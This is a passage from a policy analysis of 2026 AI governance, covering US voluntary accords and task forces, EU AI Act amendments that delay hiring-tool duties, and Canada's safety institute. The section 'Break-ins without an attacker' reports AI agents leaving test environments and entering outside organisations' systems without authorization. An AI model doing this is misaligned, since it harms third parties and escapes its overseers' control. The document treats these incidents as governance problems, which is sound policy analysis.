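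Keeping secret the terms on which companies share their models is harder to defend than keeping a benchmark secret, because publishing the terms would not help anyone attack a power station. The terms would show whether testers look only at cyber abilities or also at biology and deception, what happens when they find a problem, and whether a company can leave. The June order leaves all of these questions open. Companies could ask about the terms at the White House, but the public, which bears much of the risk, could not.

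The administration did not always rely on voluntary cooperation. By 9 July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service mentions the suspension in a single clause, as an example of the administration's "other approaches", and gives neither its legal basis nor its length. It suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

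The suspension makes the June order's ban on licensing look less reassuring to industry. The clause states that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize a permit system, but it does not rule out other ways for the government to stop a model. Anthropic could not treat its release as a purely private decision, despite the order's language on voluntary cooperation.

The case is encouraging for coverage because the government acted on a dangerous ability, which the British institute could not have done on its own authority. But it is also troubling, because officials use this power case by case, without published criteria, and other developers have little idea where the limit is. Some may show their models to the government early to avoid the same treatment, while others may conclude that they are better off if the government knows less about their models.

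### Break-ins without an attacker

Over the summer, several companies reported a kind of behaviour that the June order did not address. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

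The companies had not meant their models to break into those systems, so the incidents do not count as misuse, although they might have looked like it to an administrator at a hacked company. They were small-scale failures of control rather than loss of control in the strict sense.

The accidents also exposed a problem with testing models just before release. They happened during the companies' own tests, so a government review that begins a month before trusted partners get a model would come weeks or months too late to prevent them. To prevent such accidents, someone has to check how a company contains its models while it is still developing them.

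Better information inside the companies might not have been enough either. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If so, at least part of the problem was that executives did not act on their staff's warnings. The day before the report appeared, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

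### The accord

Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House on the same day. Earlier in September he had dismissed warnings that AI could lead to human extinction, and on the morning of the meeting he rejected calls for "guardrails" and promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By the evening he had signed and published an agreement on controlling AI.

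Six industry leaders signed it too: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the chief executives of Google and Meta. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, is not among the companies named in news reports. Basu and Mascellino call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that quotes the text at length, gives the document's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

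Each company promised what the accord calls four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls** to monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
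- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the same controls from outside.
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

This goes further on loss of control than anything else Trump had signed. "Alignment" is the term researchers use, and "unintended" hacking describes the summer's incidents well. The promise also covers incidents during training, which a government review before release would come too late to prevent. The board committee addresses the failure that the New York Times described at OpenAI, since executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that independent directors had also received.

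The accord even brought back some safety language, nineteen months after Vice President Vance said in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The text, which Trump and others signed, says that every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely" and that the controls are critical to "a safe future for everyone".

The audits are weaker than they sound, because an auditor is to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A firm with modest controls that work as designed could pass. Each company also finds its own auditor, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. The US center, which had been testing these companies' models, in some cases for years, has no role in the audits.

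The agreement also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised. They quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Amodei, who had called for slower development, told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility.

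Amodei's description is fairer. The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a legislator could use it as a draft that the industry has already accepted. Until that happens, a company that quietly drops its external auditor violates only a voluntary commitment.

Public opinion helps explain why a president hostile to restrictions signed the accord. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Congressional elections were five weeks away. The accord let Trump respond to those worries without limiting the companies, though it is impossible to know how much the hacking incidents also changed his mind.

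### "Super intelligence" becomes the official word

Also on 29 September, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Basu reports that he asked Congress to put the new term into law.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, which does not clearly exist yet. Many arguments about loss of control concern such systems, because people might be unable to supervise something so much cleverer. Trump uses the term for all AI. At the event where he celebrated the term, he unveiled a chatbot to help people navigate government services, and his secretary of state looked forward to passport applications without an office visit.

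The new term is therefore a less clear guide to a policy's purpose than "safety" or "security" was. A federal document on the risks of superintelligence could be about machines that escape human control, or about fraud with an ordinary chatbot. So a sudden increase in references to superintelligence in American texts after September 2026 does not mean that officials have become more worried about it.

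By 12 October the US center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The president's order on terminology was probably the reason, since agencies could no longer use "AI" in official names without ignoring it. The new name also put "innovation" ahead of "standards". Unlike the June 2025 change, which removed "safety", this one did not come with a widely reported new list of tasks, and it looks more like compliance with a style rule than a new policy.

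### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's spy agencies as director of national intelligence, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Reuters describes Clayton's new job as coordinating federal efforts to maintain American leadership in AI, which is the language of competition rather than safety or even security.

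The Force's early work was more cautious than that description suggests. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that the Force had told AI companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The White House said in November that Trump had also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on cyber risk, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

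Two years after Trump campaigned against Biden's order, his own advisers were studying cyberattacks, biological threats and the control of models, which are close to the three abilities in the order's definition. "Model control" could include preventing a system from deceiving its operators, but an official could also interpret it as control over who may use a model.

The instruction to report incidents is the closest thing to a federal reporting duty since January 2025. It is better aimed than Biden's in one respect, because it covers what models have done as well as how they perform in tests. But it is hard to enforce, because neither the accord nor the June order gives the Force legal power to demand reports, and the words "will not be tolerated" specify no penalty. The Commerce Department could make the instruction partly enforceable by using its surviving power under the Defense Production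 Act.

Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief AI officer, thought the approach could succeed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen wrote that self-regulation can be effective but that safety, security and public trust require collaboration with the government and others. Nguyen also wanted the United States to lead in identifying both security threats and safety risks. That is a reasonable standard for judging the Force, but its results were not yet due in December 2026. The 120-day period had begun by 16 October, so it ends by mid-February 2027.

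### The center stops publishing

Although the president's interest was growing, the US center reportedly stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026, the month of the executive order. In August, members of Congress began to ask why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

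Weak leadership may be part of the explanation. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the center's parent institute, has also been its acting director since then. The center's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

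The center's reporting line also changed. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, wrote in October that three senior officials of the center would report to two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In the spring, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the change was needed. In the November story, however, two former officials said the center's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

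Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury the center's findings to please the industry. This concern has some basis. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times, and the center tests OpenAI's models, among others. That does not show that anyone has changed a finding. Others think that being close to the president could bring the center influence and money. A tester with access to the president might get a dangerous model delayed when a junior office in Commerce could not.

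Both views could be right, but outsiders will have trouble finding out if the center doesn't publish its results. In 2025 the center released detailed results on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI described faults the center had found in its product. If the center now finds that an American model tends to break out of its test environment, the public may learn of it only if the developer decides to disclose it. ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether companies keep the promises in the accord.

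### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, according to Transformer, members of Congress had made three main proposals to replace much of this voluntary system with law. All three would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws such as California's.

The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, a kind of preclearance that Trump was careful not to authorize in his June order. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require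 limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would address the summer's incidents most directly. A company whose agent broke into someone else's system would be liable for the damage even if nobody intended it, so the victim would not need to identify a criminal. Evaluators inside the company could also see how it contains models during development. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

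The three proposals are mainly about dangerous models. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, is more relevant to discrimination. It would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of these bills is law.

### Coverage in December 2026

| Risk | Does the government name it? | Which body deals with it? | What duty or power applies? | Does the work go on? |
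|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, cyberattacks above all | The NSA, Treasury and CISA for the cyber framework; the US center for testing more widely | Voluntary access for up to 30 days; the government compelled one suspension, on an unclear legal basis | Yes, but the center no longer publishes results |
| Loss of control | Yes, since September, as unintended hacking, "alignment" and "model control" | The Super Intelligence Force, with companies and their auditors | An instruction to report incidents, with no known penalty; a voluntary accord; California's law | Companies have promised controls, and a federal report is under way; no published federal tests |
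| Social harms | Not in the June order or the accord | Existing regulators and courts | General civil rights and consumer law; some state laws | No new federal testing in the order or the accord |

Federal attention to loss of control grew more in 2026 than attention to any other AI risk. At the end of 2025 the federal government did not name the risk and had nobody testing for it. A year later the president had signed a promise to prevent unintended hacking, and a task force led by the intelligence chief had told companies to report it. The administration took these steps mostly without using the word "safety", under labels that would have suited a cyber defence programme.

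This coverage is still thinner than the coverage of misuse. The NSA must maintain a benchmark for cyber abilities, but no agency has a comparable order to test whether models deceive their operators or resist correction, and the accord leaves that testing to the companies. If another agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's network, California could fine a large developer that failed to report a serious incident in time. The federal government would have a signed promise and a warning from the Force, but no AI law that let it punish the company for failing to report the incident.

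## The European Union's simplification of its AI law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, lets the EU fine the developer of a dangerous AI model and binds any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. To change course, European politicians had to amend the Act clause by clause; they could not simply issue a press release or revoke an executive order. They amended it in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Act still refers to safety, and its duties for the most capable models are almost unchanged, but much of its protection against discrimination and other social harms will start 16 months later than planned.

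### What the AI Act covers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A model, such as one of OpenAI's GPTs, is a component, while a system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Systems with little or no risk escape regulation. The others fall under four sets of rules:

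- **Prohibited uses** include scoring people on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. These bans have applied since February 2025 and mostly concern social harms.
- **High-risk systems** must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some are stand-alone systems for decisions about jobs, education, credit or policing, where the main danger is social harm. Others are parts of regulated products such as medical devices and toys, where the main danger is an accident.
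- **Transparency duties** require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. They protect people from deception, whether or not anyone means to harm them.
- **Duties for general-purpose models** include documentation for all but some open models, and testing and risk reduction for the most capable ones. The Act calls the dangers of the most capable models "systemic risk". They include misuse and loss of control.

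European product law has long used "safety" to mean protection from accidents like those in the second group. For example, a surgical robot can cut in the wrong place without being misused or escaping human control in the sense that AI researchers fear. The Act therefore uses the word more broadly than the Bletchley Declaration did, usually in the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights".

### From trustworthy AI to competitiveness

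The EU began to change course before most of the Act applied. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on the EU's economy at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes the report's warning that too much regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". Draghi argued that the costs of complying with many laws add up, lower productivity and keep new firms out of the market. He wanted special consideration for small and medium-sized companies.

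The argument is plausible for regulation as a whole but harder to apply to the AI Act. American and Chinese developers must follow the same rules when they sell in Europe, so the Act does not favour them over European rivals there. But a European start-up faces the rules with its first customer, while an American one can grow at home before it deals with them. Niestadt cites some researchers who fear that the Act will slow innovation, and others who think that clear rules will raise public trust and give companies more confidence to invest.

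The Commission took up Draghi's argument in February 2025, when its work programme for the year promised a series of "omnibus" laws to simplify existing ones. It adopted the programme in the same week that Vance criticised heavy regulation in Paris. Draghi had reported five months earlier, so American pressure cannot have started the change, though it may have made the change easier to defend.

In the same programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, saying it foresaw no agreement. The 2022 proposal was meant to help people sue for damage caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that this led to the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Both rules would have helped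 claimants who cannot see how a system works.

The withdrawal removed a planned way for individuals to benefit from the AI Act in court, though it took away no existing right because the directive had never become law. Public authorities have the main responsibility for enforcing the Act, and they may be short of staff or have other priorities.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The stated aims of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) are to strengthen competitiveness and reduce burdens, and Europe is to pursue "an AI-first approach safely". The Commission also promised not to lower the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It made little use of security language. It combined the language of competitiveness with that of safety, whereas the British and American governments had mostly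 replaced safety language with other terms.

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*. She also said that technological progress had to go together with protecting fundamental values, and gave a new ban on sexual deepfakes as the example.

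### What the Omnibus changed

The official text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). These are the changes that matter most for coverage:

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
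| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | The same for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Systems that a developer judges not to be high-risk, despite their sensitive use | Public registration, with a summary of the reasons | Public registration without the summary |
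| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Equivalent rules to follow under the machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| AI-made sexual images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025 | Duties unchanged |

The Commission originally proposed that duties for high-risk AI systems start six or twelve months after it confirmed that companies had the necessary standards and guidance, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan around them, but the duties cannot start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

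Parliament and the Council also restored some of what the Commission wanted to remove. The Commission had proposed to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI and have governments promote such training instead. The final text keeps a weak duty on companies. A firm that offers its recruiters a short course on the limits of a tool that ranks applicants may meet this duty even if the recruiters learn little.

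A developer can decide that its hiring tool is not high-risk because, for example, it only does a narrow preparatory task. The Commission proposed letting such developers skip the public database. Under another compromise, they must still register, but they no longer have to publish a summary of why they think the exemption applies. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and rejected applicants will see only the developer's claim that the tool is exempt.

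The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. A feature used only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, an algorithm that makes a lift more energy-efficient is excluded unless its failure could cause the lift to fall.

One change may help reduce discrimination. Developers often need to know people's ethnicity or health to find out whether a system treats groups differently, but European law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to other systems and models, and to the organisations that use them, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. The wider exception does not require anyone to look for bias, and until December 2027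 the AI Act does not require the developer of a new hiring tool to check for discrimination.

The ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures, is the clearest gain in protection. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, as saying such tools "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Besides apps made for the purpose, companies may not offer an image generator in the EU if users can predictably make such pictures without much technical work and the company has no reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they make the pictures on purpose. The ban covers realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, and a parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

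Nudification is a social harm because it violates people's rights, and it is also misuse because somebody does it deliberately. Politicians found it easy to agree on a ban that targets an obvious wrongdoer. Discrimination by a hiring tool usually has no obvious wrongdoer, and politicians agreed to delay the rules that cover it.

### What a job applicant loses in 2027

Hiring tools are among the stand-alone systems whose duties now start in December 2027. Suppose a developer launches one in January 2027. It has learned from old personnel records that people with long career breaks tended to get lower ratings, so it ranks many mothers near the bottom. In March, a company uses it to fill an accounting job. An experienced accountant who spent four years at home with her children applies, but nobody at the company reads her application because the tool ranked her low.

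Under the original dates, the developer would have had to check its data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct any it found, before selling the tool. The employer would have had to assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell the applicant that it was using the tool to help decide on her application. A national authority could have fined either company for neglecting its duties.

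None of those duties will apply in March 2027. It is less clear whether the applicant will be able to get an explanation. The Omnibus did not postpone the article of the Act that gives people a right to know what part a high-risk system played in an important decision about them, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. She probably could not use the right until those rules apply.

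A woman rejected by a hiring program still has other legal protection. European equality law forbids sex discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program does it, and if she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machine and gives people some right to know the logic behind them. But she first has to suspect that a program rejected her, and the duty to tell her that one was used is among those now delayed.

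The abandoned liability directive might have helped her get the evidence, although probably not by 2027. Member states would have needed time to write it into national law, and its disclosure rule applied to high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for a lost job.

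Her disadvantage may last well beyond December 2027 because the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties started, unless the developer later makes significant changes to their design. When Parliament and the Council moved the starting date, the cut-off for this exemption moved with it.

| Launch of the hiring tool | Under the original dates | Under the new dates |
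|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Exempt unless significantly redesigned after 2 August 2026 | Exempt unless significantly redesigned after 2 December 2027 |
| January 2027 | Full duties from launch | Exempt unless significantly redesigned after 2 December 2027 |
| January 2028 | Full duties from launch | Full duties from launch |

The delay could therefore be permanent for the tool in the example. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so the developer could still sell an unchanged version to new employers in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

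Software rarely stays the same for long, and a significant change would bring the tool under the Act. Until authorities decide what counts as significant, a developer has a reason to describe its updates as minor, and perhaps to delay a redesign that would make the tool fairer.

### The most capable models

The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks every amendment on the Act's full text. In the chapter on these models, Parliament and the Council changed only one paragraph, which covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

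The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law, so the Act reaches more models. The developer must notify the Commission and then has four main duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to report serious incidents
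- to protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack

The Act does not explain in detail how to do any of this. For that the Commission relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must examine:

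- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control

A signatory writes a framework for how it will look for these risks and how much risk it will accept. It tests each model against the framework, adds safeguards, and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office when it releases the model. If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. Signatories also promise to report serious incidents within days, including any in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere it should not.

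Much of this resembles the frameworks that 16 companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but is backed by a law. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

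For the first year the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the date the high-risk duties would have started. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As a last resort it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The British institute, by contrast, still has to ask for access. The American government made Anthropic suspend a model in 2026, but it had no published criteria for doing so.

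These powers are limited to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is uncertain how far they cover accidents during internal tests, such as the break-ins of July 2026. They also depend on the Commission being able to use them. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, an unofficial, volunteer-style reference page, lists talks in May 2026 in which the Commission sought access to the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, European officials were still negotiating for access that they could formally demand three months later.

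The only amendment to this chapter is minor. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, but it must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its conclusion. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office power over the largest companies. The Office will now supervise most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool from a small firm that licensed the model. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, order access, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

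The European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of them moved from other work. The final law requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to be set in the EU's budget. Even with strong powers, an office with too few engineers would have trouble judging whether a developer's tests for loss of control are any good.

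### The case for the delay

The best reason for postponing the high-risk duties is that the technical standards were missing. For example, the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define that level for a hiring tool or a medical scanner. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. A developer that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the legal requirement unless there is evidence that it has not.

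The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The bodies published the first standard, on how companies should manage quality, in October 2026, two months after the duties would have started. The rest were still unfinished. Some member states were also late naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

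Developers can comply with the Act without standards, because it does not make them compulsory. But a developer would have to interpret the law itself, pay lawyers and engineers to defend that interpretation, and perhaps start again once the standards appeared. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so the original date might have helped the firms that Europe's politicians least wanted to help. For this reason, SME United, an association for small businesses, asked the EU to tie the duties to the standards.

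According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that its proposals would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. About half of that, €222.75 million, came from dropping the duty to train staff, which Parliament and the Council then partly restored. The new dates for high-risk systems accounted for €68 million to €204 million, and the higher figure is less than 50 cents per person in the EU.

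Nobody weighed these savings against a comparable figure for harm. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and thought there were no real alternatives to compare. That reasoning is hard to accept for a change that leaves job applicants without certain protections for 16 months. There were also alternatives, such as a shorter delay or a delay for small companies only. Two months earlier, Parliament had asked for impact assessments of all new laws.

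### The case against

The most detailed objections came from Europe's data protection authorities, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective, but were "sincerely concerned" about its effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly. They also pointed out that more systems would be exempt from the Act as older products, an exemption they had opposed since 2021.

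The authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. That was a sensible compromise, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant that it is using a ranking tool. But Parliament and the Council postponed that duty along with the rest.

The lack of standards does not justify the wider exemption for older systems either. Lawmakers could have given companies until December 2027 to comply and still required every tool launched after August 2026 to meet the rules by then. Developers would have had the same time to prepare. Adapting products already on sale would have been a real cost, but developers had known since 2024 that the rules were coming.

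The authorities used the Commission's own figures to argue against ending the registration duty. The change would have helped at most 1,485 companies and saved each about €100 a year, or €148,500 in total. The public would have lost a way to see which developers had exempted themselves. This was probably the weakest of the proposed savings, and lawmakers kept the database.

The authorities had less success with their objection to lighter rules for mid-sized companies. They argued that a developer's size is a poor indicator of the harm its product can do, because software spreads easily. Software from a firm with 40 employees could rank millions of applicants. The final text nevertheless extends simplified paperwork and lower maximum fines to firms somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized companies.

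Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the project more broadly. Niestadt reports that a coalition of these groups and trade unions had called for a halt to any reopening of the AI Act shortly before the Commission published its proposal. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought the changes went far beyond the "targeted" ones that the Commission described. Most of the duties these groups were defending had not yet applied, so neither they nor the Commission could cite evidence of how those duties worked in practice.

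Some supporters of lighter regulation were dissatisfied too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they only delay its requirements. She is right that the main requirements survive. A new hiring tool in 2028 will face nearly the same duties that lawmakers agreed on in 2024. This will disappoint companies that wanted a simpler law, but the delay is what matters to someone applying for a job in 2027.

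The treatment of general-purpose models also weakens the argument based on missing standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models, but their developers had been under legal duties for more than a year, with the Code of Practice as a substitute. The Commission could have tried something similar for hiring tools. A single code would not have suited all high-risk systems, because thousands of firms, many of them small, make or adapt them for very different uses, while only a few dozen well-funded companies build large general-purpose models. But a short code for recruitment alone might have been feasible.

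### Coverage after the Omnibus

| Risk | Does the law name it? | Which body deals with it? | What duty or power applies? | Does the work go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, and the Code spells out weapons and cyberattacks | The AI Office | Binding duties for the most capable models; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers test and report to the AI Office, but the public sees little of it |
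| Loss of control | Yes, and the Code makes signatories examine it | The AI Office | As for misuse, with doubts about accidents in internal tests | As for misuse |
| Social harms | Yes, in more detail than the other two | National authorities, and the AI Office for many of the largest companies' systems | Bans in force, with one added; most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later | Standards unfinished and some authorities late |

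National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause in regulation. The warning is certainly right for developers of frontier models, though sellers of hiring tools have had something much closer to a pause. Frontier developers' duties have grown stricter since 2024, as first the rules and then the fines took effect, and they cover loss of control more firmly than anything in Britain or the United States.

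The same arguments could return in 2027. Lawmakers told the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time to avoid another delay, but set no penalty if it fails. The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws, which could lead to more amendments. If most standards are still missing next autumn, companies will be able to ask for another extension on the same grounds as this one. Each added month would let more systems onto the market under the exemption for older products.

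## Canada, Japan, South Korea and China: did the change reach other countries?

Canada, Japan and South Korea each founded an AI safety institute in 2024 and kept "safety" in its name when Britain and the United States dropped the word from theirs in 2025. China would have found the change hard to make, because Chinese normally uses one word for both safety and security. If the retreat was general, it should still show in these four governments' promises, laws and spending.

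### Canada: a retreat in 2025 and a return in 2026

Canada came close to passing a binding AI law. In 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-27, part of which would have required companies to reduce the risks of harm and biased output from "high-impact" AI systems. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ends unfinished bills. It lapsed because of a domestic political crisis, before President Trump took office and a month before the Paris summit.

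Canada's language changed in June 2025, when Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said in his first speech that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. Solomon argued that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. He still wanted rules on privacy and data, and said the old bill was "not gone".

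His argument is reasonable for frontier models, which Canada mostly imports, but much weaker for the systems the bill was mainly about. A rule for Canadian banks that use AI to decide on loans would work whether or not the United States and China had one.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) kept its name and a broad mandate. The US center adopted the same acronym in June 2025. The Government of Canada's page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists risks from fraud and impersonation, and from systems that may be dangerous or "hinder human oversight", a risk close to loss of control.

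Much of the institute's work consists of grants. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the institute's C$27 million research programme would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility of a superhuman AI threatening humanity's survival. The programme's directors set that priority four months before Solomon's speech. The first ten projects received C$100,000 each, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. They included a tool to detect foreign interference, research on aligning AI with human values, and a project led by Yoshua Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Research of that kind bears directly on loss of control, although the directors had set existential risk aside.

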